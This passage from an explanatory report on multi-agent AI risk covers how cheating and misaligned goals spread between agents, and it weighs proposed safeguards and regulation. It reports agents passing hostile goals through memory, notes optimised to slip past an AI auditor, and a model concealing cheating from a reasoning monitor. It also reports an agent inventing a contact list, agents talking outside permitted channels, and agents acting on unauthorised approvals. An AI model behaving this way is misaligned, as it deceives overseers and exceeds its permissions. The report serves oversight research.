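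The best way to link agents may depend on what is spreading between them. Vaid found that cheating spread somewhat further in random networks than in tightly clustered ones (34 per cent compared with 26), although the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite for doubtful claims. A likely explanation is that one example can be enough for cheating to spread, so links to distant parts of the network help it travel, while a doubtful claim needs several endorsements, which are more easily found in a cluster. De Marzo and colleagues also leave open which networks reduce conformity.

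Limiting memory has clearer results. Das and colleagues measured the share of runs in which a misaligned goal passed to a later agent and led it to act. Having an AI auditor check each note before an agent could save it reduced this share from 58 to 27 per cent. The auditor was more effective against openly harmful goals (48 to 14 per cent) than against less obvious ones (68 to 40 per cent). In a matched set of cases, auditing reduced the share from 71 to 34 per cent, and removing the memory tool reduced it to 11 per cent. Goals still passed on in those remaining runs because other storage also lasted between sessions. Removing memory also prevents agents from using it to pass on useful knowledge.

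### Adaptive agents, long periods and human supervisors

In two of the tests, the researchers deliberately adapted the text to get past the countermeasure but kept the agents' weights fixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for new messages that would spread among warned agents and did not find any that worked well, though they describe their search method as unoptimised. Das and colleagues optimised notes against their auditor, and these got through about as often as the agents' own notes.

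A verifier that performs well in a single test could become less reliable if developers reward agents for satisfying it. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues, who made a monitor of a model's reasoning part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

The tests were also short. Vaid's networks and Chang and colleagues' games lasted five rounds, and Hu and colleagues' teams started over with each problem. Das and colleagues followed goals through 100 sessions of unrelated work, but without the auditor. Some goals died out without it. In one case, a later agent recognised the inherited note as hostile and added a warning to memory, and the goal stopped spreading. But in five of the eight cases where memory kept growing, agents acted on the goal nearly as often after 100 sessions as at the start, so waiting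 for agents to correct themselves is unreliable.

None of these experiments tested whether a person could supervise the measures. The reviewers and auditors were AI models, and the audit that reversed an acceptance was a line of text. If people were involved, false alarms would also take up their time. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10 per cent of 1,000 sound submissions a day, and a person needs five minutes to settle each dispute. The false alarms alone would take more than eight hours a day. A supervisor who falls behind may start approving disputed work without reading it, which would let through cheats that the verifier had caught.

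## Proposed institutional safeguards

In most tests of countermeasures, one team of researchers controlled every agent, message and file. A company loses that control once its agents deal with agents owned by others. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts safeguards by who can apply them. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, produced the report for the Australian government. Most of the safeguards come from computer security, financial markets and ordinary management. People have little experience of using them on groups of AI agents, so the case for them rests mainly on analogy with those fields.

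### Three settings

In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a software company that runs its own coding agents can decide what each may do, read all their logs and shut them all down. In a shared environment, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as when sellers' agents compete in a marketplace whose operator sets the terms. In an open environment, agents interact with unknown parties on the public internet, and there is no central authority.

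A safeguard needs somebody who can see what the agents are doing and make them comply. An organisation that runs all the agents can do both. When several companies share rules, each sees only its own agents and relies on the agreement, or on the marketplace operator, for everything else. It also can't undo a payment or recall data by itself once another company has it. In an open environment, nobody can make a stranger's agent identify itself, keep records or stop, so a company can only restrict its own agents and treat all others as possible adversaries.

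| Safeguard | One organisation | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The organisation issues it | Members use a common register | Some agents adopt voluntary standards |
| Pauses | The organisation can stop every agent | The operator can stop activity on its platform | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |
| Limits on channels | The organisation sets them all | The operator sets them where members' agents meet | Each organisation can limit only its own side |
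| Group tests | The organisation tests the whole system | Members test together if the agreement requires it | Each organisation tests against imitation strangers |
| Incident reports | Staff report internally | The agreement can require members to report | Organisations share reports if they choose |

A company that builds a service agent for human customers may not notice when one of them sends an AI agent instead. The system then contains an agent that the company does not govern, which makes it harder to oversee. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. That is a reason to agree on shared rules soon, since they will be harder to add once many agents depend on other arrangements.

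### Identity and records of delegation

On OpenAI's message board, one agent treated another's "GO" as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give one. Reid and colleagues propose giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier, tied to a named person or organisation. A record would show who delegated each task and with what permissions. Each further delegation would carry narrower permissions, and the system would check them again before any important action. This could stop agents taking permission from one another, if the system refuses unauthorised requests as well as recording them.

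An agent's spending limit can change during a task, so it matters when the agent checks it. In an example from the report, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A log would help the company find the mistake afterwards, but only a second check just before closing the deal could have prevented the purchase.

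Records of origin could also stop a false belief from becoming established. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. The mix of models did not prevent the mistake, but a label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, might have exposed it.

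These records require engineering time and storage, and repeated checks slow the agents down. The records cannot always show who is responsible, because some harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. Under shared rules, each company can sign its own part of the record. The signature commits the company to that account but does not prove that the account is true.

The main obstacle in an open environment is that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. The technical standards exist, and Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites, as a model. When agents aren't linked to their real owners, a count of agents can greatly overstate the number of people behind them. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents per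 person. An agent that conforms to the majority there could be following just a few people.

### Pauses triggered by abnormal activity

Some feedback loops run too fast to diagnose in time. The five-second trading pause in the 2010 flash crash worked even though no one had diagnosed the cause, and Reid and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for agents. A company could cap how many actions an agent takes or how much it spends. A platform operator could monitor total activity, slow all agents when it passes one threshold and stop them at a higher one. Compulsory delays before a transaction becomes final would also give people time to cancel it.

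Pauses also interrupt legitimate work, and the rarer harmful surges are, the larger the share of pauses that will be false alarms. Suppose a harmful surge happens on one day in 1,000, and the circuit breaker catches 95 per cent of surges but also trips on 1 per cent of ordinary days. There will be about ten false pauses for every real one. An operator that loses money on each pause may raise the threshold until the breaker no longer catches real surges.

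A circuit breaker also misses feedback loops that build slowly. The rise in German petrol margins took about a year to begin, and probably no single day looked abnormal. Stopping one agent may not be enough, because agents it started can keep running unless the shutdown order reaches them too. A pause also only delays the problem. After the July outage, OpenAI resumed its tests with the same kind of agents.

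In an open environment, a problem can spread through several platforms, and no operator can stop it alone. Reid and colleagues note that it is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everybody's business to contain a failure. Governments could settle that question in advance, as they have for some emergencies.

### Limits on shared channels

An organisation can reduce contagion between agents by limiting what they send one another. Reid and colleagues' main proposal is to replace free text with forms that have fixed fields. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, it would see that the departure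 airport field was empty and ask for the airport.

Forms work less well between organisations because each may read the same fields differently. A buyer might order 18 bags of coffee for 7 March by entering "18" and "03-07-2026", and the supplier might read these as 18 crates for 3 July. A shared vocabulary would help, but someone has to negotiate and maintain it.

The larger drawback is that a narrow channel blocks useful messages along with harmful ones. In Vaid's experiments, honest agents greatly reduced cheating by posting warnings in a team chat. A form without a field for objections would have blocked those warnings. Organisations that adopt forms should include a way to raise concerns, preferably one that reaches a person.

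Restricting official channels may not stop agents from communicating. OpenAI intended the agents in its July tests to work separately, but they found a way to communicate. Whoever restricts the channels also has to monitor for communication outside them, which is feasible for one organisation but much harder across several.

### Testing groups before release

A company usually decides whether to release an agent after testing it alone. Reid and colleagues propose testing the whole group together in an isolated environment, with the tools and shared files it will use after release. Testers would start with a few agents and limited permissions, then add more. They would also deliberately introduce faults, such as a corrupted message, and observe whether the group contained or amplified them. This could reveal a propagation factor above 1 before the agents reached customers.

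Testing groups of agents takes many runs. Four agents form six pairs, while 16 form 120, and testers have to repeat each run because the same starting point can lead to different results. Under shared rules, companies would also need a neutral place to test their agents together, because none of them can accurately copy a competitor's agents.

Even a good test can go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests against a few rivals but competes with dozens six months later. Regular retesting would help, but it would make testing a permanent expense.

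### Incident reports and outside investigators

When companies report incidents, a failure at one can lead to corrections at others. Public databases of AI incidents already exist, but they mostly record harm that has become public. The smaller failures that companies find internally are often the most useful for prevention, but companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about them. A marketplace could require its members to report these failures. Outside such marketplaces, a law might be necessary, perhaps with protection for companies that report promptly.

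A report helps only if it reaches someone with the authority to act. An OpenAI team saw the message board in late May, but this information never reached the leaders of the July response. A reporting rule should therefore specify who receives a report, how quickly they must respond and who may stop the agents.

Outside investigators can check a company's account of its own failure. After the attack on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues reported on the agents' reasoning and identified gaps in the records. But investigators depend on the company for access and data, and a company that dislikes their findings could refuse access next time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support independent assessments and to set safety and security requirements for AI developers. Government support could make investigators less dependent on the companies they examine.

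### What OpenAI has changed

In its August account of the incident, OpenAI committed to stronger isolation between agents' workspaces, tighter limits on internet access and much wider monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It also promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. After a severe alert, the people on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

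At the average pace of the July message board's first three hours, a group of agents would post about 200 messages in half an hour. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to stop the agents automatically.

Other commitments concern the agents' behaviour, which the repairs in early July did not change. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from agents without authority, and to stay within their original task. If this training works, it would weaken the loop by changing the behaviour that drives it. One test would be to give groups of retrained agents the same unsolved tasks and see whether they stop.

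The new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The incident was one reason, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

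In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It also maintains a public page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

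EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), staff can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These figures come from OpenAI's own statement, and the 35 seconds do not include the time staff take to decide to stop the models, which was the slow part of the process in the summer.

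### Keeping decisions with people

Better control of agents would not by itself stop people from delegating too much. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that each handover to agents could look reasonable and remain well controlled while people's overall influence declined. Other proposals therefore address the feedback loop that involves people's reliance on agents.

The most direct safeguard is to reserve certain decisions for people, especially those that are irreversible or have serious consequences. Human decisions take time, so a company that adopts this rule alone may lose business to faster competitors. Binding the whole industry to the rule would remove that disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

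A common objection to requiring human approval is that the reviewer may approve whatever the machine proposes without scrutiny. Automation bias makes this likely, and a heavy workload makes it worse. An official with seven working hours and 420 proposals to decide has one minute for each. If the office reserves the 42 most serious cases for the official and automates the rest, each reserved case gets ten minutes, but nobody reviews the other 378. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and, when the queue exceeds the cap, slowing the agents down or adding reviewers.

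An organisation can also test whether its reviewers catch flawed proposals. It could plant 20 among the real ones and compare reviewers who have plenty of time with reviewers working at their normal pace. If the first group rejects 18 and the second only 6, both have complied with a rule that a human must sign, but review at the normal pace has lost most of its protective value. The test covers only the kinds of flaw that the organisation thought to plant. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or reverse its actions. Otherwise, they can be blamed for decisions they had no real chance to change.

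Reid and colleagues suggest having people decide a share of cases themselves to maintain their skills. These decisions could also be compared with the machine's. But if the machine is usually better, the people whose cases go to humans may get worse decisions. The colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill doctors lose, so they give little guidance on how large the share should be.

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies for society as a whole. The first is to measure human influence, for example by tracking what share of important corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular culture it produces. Statistical agencies could do this fairly cheaply, and people might then notice a loss of influence while they could still respond. But a count of decisions can overstate that loss, since people may delegate many choices and keep the power to reverse them.

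They also suggest limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to help pay for human participation. Governments would have to impose these limits and accept slower growth. Companies could threaten to move abroad, as in the earlier tax example, so the limits would probably need an international agreement.

Their third group of proposals would strengthen human institutions with faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. These could help citizens notice harmful changes and act together. They could also deepen people's reliance on AI, and large organisations might still benefit more than individuals even if both had equally good AI advisers. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping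 gradual disempowerment.

### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The EU has postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

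Article 14 refers to an AI system and does not mention groups of agents. If a company sold a team of agents as a single hiring product, Article 14 would probably require that people be able to oversee the whole team. If two companies' agents met in a marketplace, each would probably count as a separate system, and Article 14 would not require anyone to oversee their interactions. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so Article 14 would probably not have covered OpenAI's July tests even if it had already applied.

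The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary US arrangement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

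The Accord could reach some cases that Article 14 misses, because an auditor of a whole company could examine how its agents interact, including in internal tests. Whether auditors do this may depend on minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. Companies will hire their own auditors, and a company that has not signed does not have to hire one. Even among the six signatories, a failure that arises between two companies' agents could fall outside both audits.
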